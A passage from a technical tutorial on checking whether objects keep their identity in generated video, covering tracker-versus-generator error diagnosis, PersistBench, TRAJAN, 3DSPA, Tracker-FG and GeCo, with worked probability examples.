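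If a lawful explanation fits, the flag is a false alarm, and the error is in the check's rules even if the tracker worked correctly. No lawful explanation fits here, so the ball should be in view.

### Searching the frames again

The next test is to run a detector on the frames around the event, such as frames 35 to 50, without giving it the track. The detector treats each frame separately, so a bad outline in the tracker's memory cannot affect its results. This detector must differ from the one in the original check, at least in its settings, or it will return the same boxes. Another option is to search each frame for the region that looks most like a crop of the ball from frame 38. He and colleagues use DINOv3 features in this way to find an object in the first frame where it should be visible.

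If the detector finds the ball in frame 40, the flag is almost certainly a tracker error. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence of a generator error, because the blur that caused the tracker to fail may also make the detector miss the ball.

Suppose that, at a low confidence threshold, the detector finds 60% of streaks like this one and returns a false box somewhere in the picture in 30% of frames. A 200-by-200-pixel window around the ball's expected position covers 1.9% of the picture, so if false boxes fall evenly across the picture, one lands in the window in about 0.6% of frames. If tracker and generator errors are equally likely before this check, a box in the window raises the probability of a tracker error to 99%, while an empty window raises the probability of a generator error to only 71%.

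The 60% is invented, but a reviewer can estimate the real figure by pasting a pale streak 80 pixels long onto the floor in copies of several of the clip's frames and running the detector on them. If the detector misses most of the streaks, its failure to find the ball is weak evidence that the ball is absent. Movement also helps separate real detections from false ones, because boxes on the ball should shift by about 60 pixels per frame, while a false box on a reddish tile stays where it is.

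The same search works for other flags. For a sudden appearance, the detector searches the frames before the track begins, since the object may already have been there. When a ball seems to become an apple, the detector searches for both. If frame 39 already contains the ball and the apple, the tracker probably moved from one to the other. If frame 39 contains only the ball and frame 40 contains only the apple, in the same place, the generator probably changed the object.

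### Tracking backwards

An object that is hard to track forward through a blurred stretch may be easier to track backward. The point tracker in *ProTracker* (2025) uses this idea. It makes a forward pass through the video, then a backward pass from the last frame that concentrates on points the forward pass marked as hidden. If the backward pass finds such a point visible, the tracker keeps the backward result.

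For the kitchen ball, the reviewer starts a new track where the detector finds the ball again, say in frame 46, and tracks it backward through the clip. If this track stays on the ball through frames 42, 41 and 40 and meets the old track in frame 39, the original tracker lost a visible ball. If it ends in frame 43, the ball may be missing from frames 40 to 42 or too blurred to follow from either direction. If no later frame contains a ball, the reviewer has nowhere to start the new track.

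*Investigating the trackability of landmarks in NBI and WLI* (2026), a paper on tracking in endoscopy video, measures how well the two directions agree. It starts the backward track at the forward track's final position and calculates the distance between the two positions in every frame:

$$e_t = \lVert p_t^{fwd} - p_t^{bwd} \rVert$$

A small error in every frame means that the tracker retraced its path, while a large error indicates drift or uncertainty. This check doesn't require anyone to mark the true positions by hand.

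This comparison is especially useful when a track continues on the wrong object. Suppose the track moves from the ball to a red apple at frame 40, and the reviewer then tracks backwards from the apple. If the tracker switched to an apple that had been lying on the floor since the start, the backward track should stay on the apple until frame 1, far from the ball's early positions. If the generator turned the ball into the apple, no apple exists before frame 40, so the backward track has to end there, continue on the ball or jump elsewhere. To protect a tracker from switching objects, *BackTrack* (2023) tracks backwards from a recent crop to test whether it is good enough to become the tracker's new reference image.

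A small error does not prove that the object was there. If the generator leaves out a steadily rolling ball for 12 frames and then draws it where it would have been, a tracker that predicts motion can follow the same path across the gap in both directions. The error is then zero, even though those frames show only bare floor along that path. So the reviewer still has to check what the frame shows at the positions in the backward track.

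### Enlarging the picture

If the tracker lost the ball because it was small, an enlarged crop may solve the problem. Suppose the tracker shrinks every frame to a width of 512 pixels, which makes the ball about 5 pixels wide. If the reviewer gives the tracker only a 480-pixel-wide region of the original frame, the ball is about 21 pixels wide. At 60 pixels per frame, the ball would need eight frames to cross that region, so one fixed crop can cover frames 40 to 42.

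If the tracker follows the ball through the crop, the flag was a tracker error, and size was at least part of the cause. If it loses the ball again, the cause is still unknown. Enlarging a frame does not restore detail lost to blur, and it enlarges the ball's movement as much as the ball. Higher resolution may not improve a tracker's visibility output either, as Chen and colleagues found with AllTracker.

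The crop should also cover some frames before the flag, where the ball is clearly visible. If the tracker cannot follow the ball even there, its failure in frame 40 provides no new information.

### Reading the tracker's uncertainty

Many trackers output a certainty estimate, which gives further evidence without another model. GenPT's sampled paths, for example, spread out when the point is behind an occluder. Tesfaldet and colleagues show that the paths also spread out on plain surfaces, where neighbouring spots look alike, and when the object turns and hides the point. A rolling ball hides the point this way on every turn, although the ball itself stays in view.

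A wide spread in frame 40 is therefore poor evidence that the ball vanished. Frame 46 is more useful. If most paths converge on the ball there, the tracker has found it again, and the reviewer can track backwards from that frame. If the paths gather in two places, the tracker may be confusing the ball with a similar object.

GenPT also gives each position a confidence value. Tesfaldet and colleagues train it to predict the tracker's own error, using the target

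$$C = 1 - \frac{\min(e^2, 16^2)}{16^2}$$

where *e* is the distance in pixels between the predicted and true positions. An error of 8 pixels corresponds to a confidence of 0.75, and an error of 16 pixels or more to 0.

This confidence value is only a moderate guide to which path is right. On hidden points in the black-bar test, sampling five paths and keeping the one with the highest confidence raised GenPT's score from 63.7 to 65.3. Choosing the path closest to the true position would have raised it to 69.6, so selecting by confidence achieved about a quarter of the possible gain.

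For the kitchen ball, a sudden drop in confidence at frame 40 could come from either a tracker error or a generator error. A decline that begins several frames earlier suggests a gradual cause, such as increasing blur, but the same pattern could appear if the generator slowly fades the ball out.

### Asking another tracker

Different trackers often fail in different frames. *Real-World Point Tracking with Verifier-Guided Pseudo-Labeling* (Aydemir, Güney and Xie, 2026) compared six point trackers on real video and found their errors were "only weakly correlated". A tracker that does well on one dataset can also do badly on another. BootsTAPNext came second on DAVIS but last on RoboTAP, a set of robot videos.

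To exploit these differences, Aydemir and colleagues built a verifier, a model that compares the image around each tracker's predicted position with the image around the original point. In each frame, it selects the tracker whose position seems most reliable. When the verifier chose among five trackers, the selected positions scored 81.1 on DAVIS and 83.1 on RoboTAP, compared with 77.7 and 78.0 for selection without it.

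A reviewer could run several trackers on the kitchen ball and have the verifier select a position in frame 40, but the verifier cannot reject every candidate. Its reliability values always add up to 1 across the trackers, so it ranks one position highest even if all of them are on bare floor. Its training also skips frames in which the point is hidden, and Aydemir and colleagues determine visibility by a majority vote among the trackers. A flag for a vanished ball depends on that vote, which the verifier does not improve.

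A second tracker is most useful when it gives a position the reviewer can inspect. If it places the ball 60 pixels further along in frame 40 and an enlarged crop shows a streak there, the first tracker made an error. If the crop shows only floor, the second tracker may have estimated the ball's path through frames where the ball is actually missing. If both trackers lose the ball, either the generator left it out or the streak was too faint for either to detect.

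### Adding a vision-language model

PersistBench (He et al.) uses a tracker and a vision-language model to test whether video models remember objects that leave view. It contains 2,000 pairs of clips cut from 360° footage. In each pair, the object leaves view in the first clip and stays in view in the second, which is the reference. The video model must generate the second clip from the first. DINOv3 finds the object in the generated video, SAM 2 tracks it, and the vision-language model Qwen3.8-27B judges whether the tracked region still shows it.

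The object-permanence score is the share of frames in which both models report the object:

$$Perm = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}[SAM_t \land VLM_t]$$

*T* is the number of frames that count towards the score. *SAM* is true when SAM 2 returns a non-empty outline, and *VLM* is true when the vision-language model recognises the object inside it.

He et al. give three examples to show why they need both SAM 2 and a vision-language model. In one, the target tree disappears while other trees remain. SAM 2 correctly stops tracking it, but the vision-language model on its own mistakes another tree for the target. In the other two, the object decays into a blob. SAM 2 keeps following the blob, but the vision-language model correctly rejects it.

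PersistBench gives the vision-language model only a crop around SAM 2's outline. If the outline is empty, PersistBench marks the object as absent without querying the vision-language model. The vision-language model can therefore override SAM 2 when SAM 2 follows a ruined object, but it cannot correct SAM 2 when SAM 2 loses an object that is still visible.

The instructions to the vision-language model also tell it to accept changes in colour, texture and details of shape, since PersistBench scores appearance separately. Applied to the kitchen ball, the rule should give these results:

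| What the frame shows | SAM 2's outline | Vision-language model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball | On the ball | Accepts it | Present |
| A shapeless red blob | On the blob | Rejects it | Absent |
| Bare floor | Empty | Not asked | Absent |
| A blurred ball that SAM 2 has lost | Empty | Not asked | Absent |
| The ball, now blue | On the ball | Accepts it | Present |
| Bare floor with an identical ball nearby | On the other ball | Accepts it | Present |

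The last three results are wrong for an identity check. If the tracker permanently loses the ball, PersistBench's score cannot exceed the simple count of tracked frames, whether or not the ball vanished.

PersistBench can also miss short defects. To save time, it first runs the vision-language model on at most 16 frames, spread evenly over the clip. If two neighbouring samples get the same answer, it applies that answer to all the frames between them, except those with an empty outline. In a 120-frame clip, the samples are about eight frames apart. If the ball turns into a blob for six frames between two samples and SAM 2 keeps following it, PersistBench counts the ball as present in those frames.

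To investigate a single flag, the reviewer should choose the crop without relying on the tracker that lost the ball. The crop can be centred on the ball's expected position in frame 40, or on a position from the detector or the backward track. The reviewer shows it to the vision-language model along with a clear picture of the ball and, as a control, some crops of bare floor. If the model reports a ball in the bare-floor crops, its answer about frame 40 is useless.

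The model should also be allowed to answer that it cannot tell. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested models on videos of visual noise in which words, objects and scenes become visible only through changes over time. The models invented content unrelated to the correct answers. A pink streak is easier to see because it leaves some colour in each frame, but a very faint ball may be noticeable mainly because it moves. A human reviewer can step back and forth through the frames to look for that movement, and should record the cause as undetermined if the streak is still doubtful.

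### How PersistBench does on real video

He and colleagues also ran their scoring method on the real reference videos as a control. The table gives the permanence scores, with separate columns for the parts of the clip in which the object was inside or outside the view given to the video models. The reference video shows the object throughout.

| Type of object | Inside the models' view | Outside the models' view |
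|---|---|---|
| Static | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Moving | 99.96% | 99.62% |

PersistBench therefore wrongly marked the object as absent in at most 0.38% of frames. But these videos are easier to check than most. When He and colleagues built the dataset, they discarded any object that SAM 3 lost in the middle of a clip, which removed objects that are hard to track. SAM 2 had also helped to draw the reference outlines, and this test used it to track the same objects again. The vision-language model's task was also easy, because it compared two crops of the same real frame.

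The dataset also contains no small objects, because He et al. drop a clip if the object's outline ever covers less than 2% of the picture. In a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel picture, a ball 200 pixels wide covers only 1.5%, and one 20 pixels wide covers about 0.015%. The filter would exclude both, so the high scores on real video don't measure how the method would perform on either ball.

Small objects could cause another problem in PersistBench's appearance score. This score compares the object in the generated and reference videos by averaging DINOv2 features over the image patches inside each outline. If an outline covers no patch, the program uses every patch in the frame. At PersistBench's working resolution, the 20-pixel ball would be about 5 pixels wide, while a patch is 14 pixels wide. If neither outline covered a patch, the program would compare the whole kitchen in both videos, and the similarity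 could be high even if the ball had changed completely. If only one outline covered no patch, the program would compare the ball in one video with the whole kitchen in the other. The size filter should make this rare in PersistBench, but anyone using the method on small objects should mark such frames as unusable.

### When two checkers make the same mistake

Agreement between two checkers is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each one falsely flags a share *p* of the tracks without a generator error, and their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*. A correlation of 0 means that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make the same mistakes. The probability that both falsely flag the same track is

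$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two checkers each have a false-alarm rate of 10%, the chance that both raise a false alarm is 1% if their mistakes are independent and 5.5% if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. When the first checker raises a false alarm, the second repeats it 10% of the time in the independent case and 55% of the time in the correlated case.

The table shows the effect on 1,000 tracks without a generator error and 50 with one. Each checker finds 80% of the generator errors. The correlation in the last row applies to both correct flags and false alarms.

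| What counts as a flag | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker flags the track | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| Two independent checkers both flag it | 32 | 10 | 76% |
| Two checkers with a correlation of 0.5 both flag it | 36 | 55 | 40% |

PersistBench, by contrast, marks an object as absent if either model fails to confirm it. If each model wrongly rejected a visible object 10% of the time, the combined rule would do so 19% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and 14.5% of the time if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5. The rule catches more ruined objects than SAM 2 alone, but it also wrongly marks more visible objects as absent.

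Two checkers can make the same mistakes even if they have nothing in common, because the same footage is hard for both. Suppose 20% of tracks show a blurred object, and each checker falsely flags half of those tracks at random and none of the others. Each then has a false-alarm rate of 10%. Both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, of all tracks, five times the 1% expected if their mistakes were independent.

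Shared components make this worse. The vision-language model in PersistBench depends on SAM 2's outline. The verifier uses image features from CoTracker3, which is also one of the trackers it evaluates. Many point trackers are trained on the same simulated scenes, so they may have the same weaknesses. A reviewer who wants a second check on the ball should therefore prefer a tool that locates the ball differently, such as a detector that works on single frames.

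Control footage can show how far two checkers' mistakes overlap. If each falsely flags 40 of 400 real tracks, independent mistakes would coincide on about 4 tracks. If they coincide on 22, the correlation is 0.5. When the flagged object is fast and blurred, the calculation is worth repeating for such objects alone, because both checkers may fail together on them more often than they do overall.

### Stable rankings can hide wrong flags

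Researchers often test a benchmark by replacing one of its models and comparing the rankings before and after. He et al. did this for PersistBench, using 200 videos and ranking 12 video models. They measured agreement between the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows the results for the permanence score when they replaced their usual tracker, SAM 2.1 Large. XMem is an older tracker with a different kind of memory.

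| Replacement tracker | Object outside the models' view | Object inside the models' view |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 2.1 Tiny | 0.993 | 0.944 |
| XMem | 0.993 | 0.790 |
| SAM 3.1 | 0.930 | 0.776 |

Without ties, the correlation for 12 models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{12(12^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the number of places that a model moves. A value of 0.993 means that two neighbours changed places. A value of 0.776 corresponds to squared moves that add up to 64, or a typical move of about 2.3 places. The ranking is less stable for objects inside the models' view, probably because many of the scores there are nearly equal. On static objects, for example, three of the video models score 99.25%, 99.29% and 99.55%, so a few frames can change their order.

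Replacing Qwen with another vision-language model had a smaller effect. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the correlation was 0.972 outside the models' view and 0.888 inside it. With Claude Sonnet 5, it was 0.993 outside and 0.916 inside.

PersistBench's ranking also agrees with human judgement. He et al. showed people pairs of generated videos and asked which contained the object for longer. They ranked the 12 models by how often each won, once using the viewers' answers and once using the permanence scores. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.944, based on 826 comparisons. He et al. note that this measures agreement between the rankings, not the accuracy of the scores. The viewers did not judge whether the object was present in each frame, so the study does not test whether individual flags are correct.

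*HumanScore* (2026), a benchmark for human movement in generated video, offers similar evidence. It replaced the method that reconstructs people's poses and ranked 13 models again. The new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original. Average scores changed by less than 2 points out of 100, though a change that small can still exceed the gap between neighbouring models.

Two trackers can produce the same ranking of generators even when most of the individual flags are wrong. Suppose three generators each produce 1,000 tracks, with generator errors in 20, 60 and 100 of them. With either tracker, the check flags all of these errors and also raises 100 false alarms per generator. The totals are 120, 160 and 200, so both rankings are correct. But if the trackers' false alarms fall on different tracks, the two sets of flags for the first generator share only 20 tracks. The other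 100 flags in each set are false alarms, which only a track-by-track comparison would reveal.

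## Using departures from expected motion as evidence

Most of the checks described so far start from one object's track. Another approach is to model how real scenes move and score how badly a video fits the model. For example, points on a rolling ball circle its centre together while points on the floor stay still. If one point on the ball shoots off alone for three frames, the movement is suspicious even though no identity label has changed. The score can show where and when to look, but it is based on estimated movement, so tracking errors can worsen it just as generator errors can.

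### TRAJAN

Allen, Doersch and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos*, introduce TRAJAN, a trajectory autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short summary and then tries to recover the original from that summary. TRAJAN scores a video in four steps:

1. BootsTAPIR, a point tracker, follows points chosen at random and marks each one as visible or hidden in every frame.
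2. An encoder compresses some of these tracks into 8,192 numbers. It skips the frames in which a point is hidden.
3. A decoder receives the summary and the position of a new point in one frame. It then predicts where that point is in all the other frames.
4. TRAJAN compares the prediction with BootsTAPIR's own track of the new point, which the encoder did not receive.

Even 1,000 tracks of 150 frames contain 300,000 coordinates, too many for the encoder to store, so it has to use regularities, such as neighbouring points moving together. Allen and colleagues trained TRAJAN on 15 million clips of real video, leaving out animations and clips with cuts. They expect it to reconstruct unrealistic motion less accurately because it has learned only from real motion.

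The score is the average Jaccard, which combines errors in position and visibility. For a tolerance of *δ* pixels,

$$J_\delta = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

A true positive (*TP*) is a visible point that the decoder marks as visible and places within *δ* pixels of BootsTAPIR's position. A false positive (*FP*) is a point that the decoder marks as visible but that BootsTAPIR marks as hidden or places more than *δ* pixels away. A false negative (*FN*) is a point that BootsTAPIR marks as visible but the decoder marks as hidden or misplaces. A misplaced visible point therefore counts as both a false positive and a false negative. If the decoder places 80 of 100 visible points correctly and misplaces 20, the result is 80/(80 + 20 + 20), or 0.67.

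The average Jaccard is the mean of the Jaccard scores at tolerances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, on a frame scaled to 256 by 256. A prediction that is always 5 pixels off fails at the first three tolerances and passes at the last two, so it scores 0.4.

TRAJAN's average score on real clips outside its training data was 0.558. A score well below 1 is therefore normal, and a generated clip's score is hard to interpret without scores from comparable real footage.

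TRAJAN can also score each point over a short time window, which gives a map of suspect places and moments. In one generated video, a glove changes shape and then settles. The score drops sharply during the change, mostly because of points on and around the glove.

Averaging over a whole video can hide a brief defect in a small part of the frame. Suppose the generator deletes the kitchen ball for 12 of 120 frames and BootsTAPIR marks its points as hidden. If TRAJAN predicts the points' positions perfectly but predicts that they stay visible, their score falls from 1 to 108/120, or 0.9. A ball 200 pixels wide covers about 1.5% of the frame, so the average for the whole video falls by only about 0.0015. Among 4,096 random points, about 62 would be on this ball at any moment, but on average fewer than one would be on a ball 20 pixels wide.

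TRAJAN may not predict that the ball will stay visible. In training, Allen and colleagues gave position errors a weight of 5,000 and visibility errors a weight of 0.00000001, because equal weights made the scores agree less well with human judgement. These weights make sense for judging motion, but they give TRAJAN very little training signal about when an object should be in view.

### Distortion tests and human ratings

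Allen and colleagues tested whether TRAJAN responds to changes over time by warping real videos from UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 clips of human actions. They made one version with the same warp in every frame and another with a new warp in each frame. Single frames look about equally distorted in both, so a measure of motion should respond much more to the second version.

In comparisons of whole sets of videos, TRAJAN was the most sensitive of five methods, by more than a factor of three according to the paper's conclusion. With another formula for the distance between sets, a simpler method based on the speeds and directions of tracked points ranked first, mainly because of three negative estimates. For single videos, TRAJAN and warping error were both particularly sensitive. Warping error predicts the next frame using optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames,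 and measures how far the prediction is from the actual frame.

Allen and colleagues also asked people to rate generated videos from two existing collections, EvalCrafter and VideoPhy, with three raters per video. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the ratings and each automatic score.

| What people rated | TRAJAN, EvalCrafter | Warping error, EvalCrafter | TRAJAN, VideoPhy | Warping error, VideoPhy |
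|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent motion | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Consistent appearance | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Realism | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Realistic interactions | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

These correlations are weak. A value of 0.29 means the score accounts for about 8% of the variation in the human ranking. Agreement was better on EvalCrafter videos with medium or fast camera movement, where TRAJAN reached 0.44 for motion and 0.51 for appearance. Averaging the scores for each of 11 generators gave a correlation of 0.9 for realism, but as with PersistBench, ranking generators well does not show that individual scores are right.

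A method could agree perfectly with the raters and still misjudge defects. Different raters' scores for the same video differed by about half as much as one rater's scores varied across the whole collection. The raters also scored a video of dogs playing poker as inconsistent, although its motion and appearance seemed steady to Allen and colleagues.

In EvalCrafter's original ratings, the amount of movement alone had a correlation of −0.58 with rated consistency, stronger than TRAJAN's 0.52. People tended to rate videos with more movement as less consistent, and trackers also make more mistakes on them. When Allen and colleagues compared only videos with similar amounts of movement, TRAJAN's correlation fell to 0.33, so movement explains much, but not all, of the original agreement.

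### Adding depth and appearance

TRAJAN receives only point tracks, so it has no information about what the points belong to. *3DSPA* (Chandna and Allen, 2026) uses a depth model to turn CoTracker3 tracks into 3D paths and adds DINOv2 features of the image around each point. The encoder receives half of the tracks and the decoder predicts the other half.

Chandna and Allen tested 3DSPA on IntPhys 2, the benchmark of matched possible and impossible videos. The table shows how often each version scored the possible video higher, first with a fixed camera and then with a moving one. Guessing would give 50%.

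| Version | Objects continue to exist | Objects keep their shape | Objects follow a continuous path |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAJAN | 44% / 50% | 55% / 59% | 54% / 49% |
| TRAJAN with depth | 65% / 60% | 46% / 66% | 50% / 59% |
| TRAJAN with image features | 62% / 76% | 75% / 73% | 79% / 74% |
| 3DSPA, with both | 77% / 75% | 73% / 76% | 67% / 69% |
| People | 100% / 99% | 97% / 90% | 99% / 94% |

TRAJAN, which uses only motion, did little better than guessing at detecting violations on all three. Most of 3DSPA's improvement over TRAJAN came from the image features. 3DSPA still got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong on whether objects continue to exist, and comparing matched videos is easier than judging a single clip.

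3DSPA also agrees much better with human ratings than TRAJAN does. On VideoPhy-2, a set of generated action videos, its correlation with ratings of physical common sense was 0.74, compared with 0.19 for TRAJAN. A vision-language model trained on such ratings reached 0.76. On EvalCrafter, the correlation with rated consistency was 0.60 for 3DSPA and 0.33 for TRAJAN. However, all five TRAJAN figures in the EvalCrafter comparison are identical to those Allen and colleagues obtained with a different selection of videos, so the two methods may not have scored the same clips.

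3DSPA's score also had a high correlation, 0.58, with how well a video matched its prompt. This suggests that the score partly reflects a video's general quality, which is different from whether its objects keep their identity.

The encoder receives the image features, but the decoder predicts only positions and visibility, so 3DSPA never checks whether the features stay the same. If the kitchen ball turns from red to blue while rolling smoothly, the score will fall only if the colour change makes the predicted path less accurate. Bad depth estimates cause the opposite problem, a low score for a video with no fault. Chandna and Allen found that in some complex scenes the two-dimensional tracks were reasonable but the reconstructed three-dimensional ones were wrong.

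### Distances between neighbouring points

Babu, Mahapatra and colleagues (2025), in *DynamicEval*, use a simpler model of expected motion. On a solid object, the distance between two neighbouring points should change smoothly, if at all. Their measure, Tracker-FG, uses Grounding DINO and SAM 2 to outline each object and CoTracker to follow random points inside the outline. For each point and one of its neighbours, it calculates the distance *d* in every frame, takes a moving average, and measures the mean deviation from that average:

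$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|d_t - \bar{d}_t\right|$$

The measure then averages the result over neighbours, points and objects. It ignores movement that all the points share, so a camera pan doesn't increase its value. For the same reason, it cannot detect a ball's jump across the kitchen in one frame if the tracker follows all of the ball's points correctly.

Smoothing also hides some errors. The table shows what happens to two points that start 10 pixels apart in a 120-frame clip, assuming a five-frame moving average centred on the current frame and leaving out the ends of the clip.

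| What happens to the distance | Mean deviation |
|---|---|
| It shrinks steadily to zero as the ball collapses | 0 |
| It doubles between two frames and stays at 20 pixels | 0.1 |
| It alternates between 9 and 11 pixels | 0.8 |

The moving average follows the steady collapse exactly, so a vanishing ball gets a perfect score. The one-pixel jitter in either direction, which a tracker could easily produce on a blurred ball, scores eight times worse than the sudden doubling. Babu and colleagues do not specify the window, but any window that follows gradual change will have this weakness to some degree.

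They tested the measure on 3,000 videos from ten generators, asking people which of two videos kept its objects more consistent. Tracker-FG, averaged with VBench's subject-consistency score, matched people's choices in 58.2% of comparisons, compared with 56.2% for the VBench score alone. When all the annotators agreed, the figures rose to 62.7% and 58.8%. When results were averaged by generator, the combined score had a correlation of 0.772 with human preference, compared with 0.334 for VBench alone. The combined score was thus only a little better than chance at predicting individual choices, but much more useful for comparing generators' average results.

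Detection errors can also decide a comparison directly. If Grounding DINO finds an object in only one of the two videos, the method automatically prefers that video. Babu and colleagues justify this by noting that about 4% of their generated videos lack the requested object. But a detector that misses a small, blurred ball would make the method reject a correct video.

### Motion and depth in static scenes

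*GeCo* (Gu, Hur and colleagues, 2025) restricts the problem to scenes in which only the camera moves. The position of the camera and the depth of each point then determine how every pixel should move. GeCo subtracts this expected movement from the optical flow. It also uses the depth map of one frame to predict the depths in another and subtracts the prediction from the estimated depths. The result of each subtraction is called a residual.

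Since one residual is in pixels and the other is in units of depth, GeCo first scales them:

$$m = \frac{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}{f}, \qquad s = \frac{|e|}{D}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the horizontal and vertical movement left over, *e* is the depth left over and *D* is the depth in the current frame. The camera's focal length in pixels is *f*, assumed here to be the same in both directions. The combined score for a pixel is

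$$M = \sqrt{(c\,m)^2 + s^2}$$

where *c* is 1 if the pixel is visible in both frames and 0 if it is not.

Suppose a vase is 2 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels. If the vase stretches by 3 pixels, the motion term is 3/1,500, or 0.002. If it vanishes and reveals a wall 3 metres from the camera, the depth term is 1/3, or 0.33. A vanished object can therefore affect the score far more than a small deformation. In a generated chess scene, GeCo's map marked a bishop that turned into a queen and two pieces that merged into one.

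To test GeCo on planted defects, Gu and colleagues built WarpBench from 200 short clips of real objects and rooms, using a smooth warp to deform part of the picture. One test replaced a single frame of a clip with its warped version. The combined score was highest for that frame in 92.3% of the indoor clips but only 55.7% of the object clips. In the remaining object clips, an untouched real frame scored higher than the warped one. The motion term alone did better on objects, at 71.6%.

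The second set, OccluBench, contains 30 clips in which something hides an empty spot and then reveals a new object there. The motion term almost completely failed on these clips. Its average precision, a measure of how well the score ranks defective pixels above clean ones, was 4.4 out of 100. The depth term reached 62.4, and the two terms combined reached 83.5. Optical flow cannot match an object that was not there before, so GeCo treats the new object as a hidden area and excludes its motion.

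Hidden areas remain difficult to distinguish from defects even with depth. GeCo's visibility test treats a surface as hidden if something in front of it in the other frame is more than 2% closer to the camera. The wall behind the vanished vase counts as hidden because the vase was in front of it. The depth term can still mark such pixels, but Gu and colleagues' comparison of video generators averages only over pixels that pass the visibility test, so it may leave out some of the disappearances that the depth term was meant to catch.

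That comparison also rewards videos with little movement, because they give a generator few chances to make a mistake. LTX-Video had the best scores of all eight models on single objects and indoor scenes, although it had the highest rate of sudden events in the DynSC-Eval tests. The prompts were different, but Gu and colleagues also warn that LTX-Video often keeps the camera nearly still. In the indoor scenes, its average pixel movement added up to 21% of the frame's diagonal, compared with 122% for HunyuanVideo.

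### Noisy tracks and unusual motion

None of these methods can by itself distinguish bad motion in the video from errors in the estimate. If BootsTAPIR jumps off the blurred kitchen ball for three frames, TRAJAN receives a path with a sudden detour and will probably reconstruct it badly. It would receive much the same path if the generator had made the ball jump. TRAJAN learned from BootsTAPIR's output on real video, including its mistakes, so it may reproduce some common tracker errors, but irregular ones are harder to predict.

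Babu and colleagues argue that tracker errors can be useful, since trackers make larger errors on distorted videos and so raise the inconsistency score. This works if distortion is the main cause of tracker errors. But speed, blur and small size also cause them, and a video can contain all three without a generator error. Babu and colleagues also acknowledge that their results depend heavily on correct point tracks and optical flow, which may not be possible to get from generated videos.

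A correct track can also score badly. Suppose the 20-pixel ball rolls right at 15 pixels per frame and none of the tracks in the encoder's input lies on it. The decoder has only tracks on the floor to use, so it may predict that the ball stays still. On the scaled frame, the prediction error grows by 2 pixels with each frame before or after the starting point. If that point is near the middle of a 120-frame clip, the average Jaccard is about 0.03, even though the ball and its track are both correct.

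Real motion that differs from the training data may cause similar errors. People rated the motion of a dog walking across grass in one EvalCrafter video 4.5 out of 5, but TRAJAN scored it as unrealistic. Chandna and Allen attribute this to the dog's legs, whose movement is hard to model without depth. Frame rate could matter too. Allen and colleagues trained TRAJAN on video at 60 frames per second, while some generators produce 16, so objects move almost four times as far between frames.

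GeCo treats any moving object as a departure from the expected motion. Video generators tend to make a globe spin even when the prompt specifies a stationary one, and GeCo marks the spin as an inconsistency. The video does not match the prompt, but the globe remains the same object, so this is not an identity violation. GeCo would also mark the spin in real footage of a spinning globe.

### Defects that move smoothly

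Misses are most likely when a defect produces plausible motion. In another EvalCrafter video, a phone slowly disappears. People gave it 1.67 out of 5, but TRAJAN scored it well because the points moved smoothly. 3DSPA gave it a low score. Allen and colleagues describe a video in which a beer glass collapses into a table. All of the automatic measures in their study rated it highly.

A tracker can also make a defect look like smooth motion. If a rolling ball disappears from the video for half a second, the tracker may mark its points as hidden and continue their path. TRAJAN's encoder skips the frames with hidden points, and the path before and after the gap is typical of a rolling ball, so the reconstruction could be excellent despite the defect.

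Swaps can be just as hard to detect. If two footballers exchange shirt numbers while running normally, their motion contains no error, and TRAJAN has no information about the numbers. The following table compares the four methods.

| Method | What counts as suspicious | Violations it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| TRAJAN | Point tracks that a model of real motion cannot predict | Smooth disappearances, changes of colour, swaps |
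| 3DSPA | The same, with depth and image features added | Changes of appearance that do not affect the predicted path |
| Tracker-FG | Jitter in the distance between neighbouring points | Slow collapse, jumps of a whole object, objects the detector misses |
| GeCo | Motion or depth that camera movement cannot explain | Violations on moving objects, changes of colour without a change of shape |

### What the experiments rule out

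The distortion test shows that TRAJAN responds to more than how individual frames look, since the two versions were about equally warped in each frame. The comparison of videos with similar movement shows that TRAJAN's agreement with people does not come only from the amount of movement. GeCo's tests show that it can often locate a known defect in a static scene.

These papers do not test how much of a bad score comes from the tracker. BootsTAPIR may have lost many points when the warp changed in every frame, and its errors could have caused part of TRAJAN's response. This would not matter in the distortion test, where the defects were real, but the same errors on a blurred ball would produce a false alarm. Human ratings of whole videos cannot show how much the tracker contributed either, because nobody checked whether the frames with the worst scores contained the defects that people had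 noticed.

Researchers could test this directly on simulated video from Kubric by giving TRAJAN the exact tracks of a fast, blurred ball and then BootsTAPIR's tracks of the same ball. If the exact tracks scored 0.60 and BootsTAPIR's scored 0.45, tracker error would account for the 0.15 difference. They could then delete the ball for 12 frames and run BootsTAPIR again. If the score for points on the ball hardly changed, the method would have missed the deletion.

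## From flag counts to defect rates, rankings and training

Researchers often run a check on thousands of tracks to find out how often a generator makes mistakes, how it compares with other generators, or whether training has improved it. A raw flag count can be misleading for all three purposes because it combines correct flags with false alarms. Researchers can correct the count using the check's sensitivity and specificity, or have people review a sample of the tracks.

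### From a flag rate to a defect rate

The defect rate *D* is the share of tracks that contain a generator error, and the flag rate *F* is the share that the check flags. If *Se* is the sensitivity and *Sp* is the specificity, then

$$F = D \cdot Se + (1-D)(1-Sp)$$

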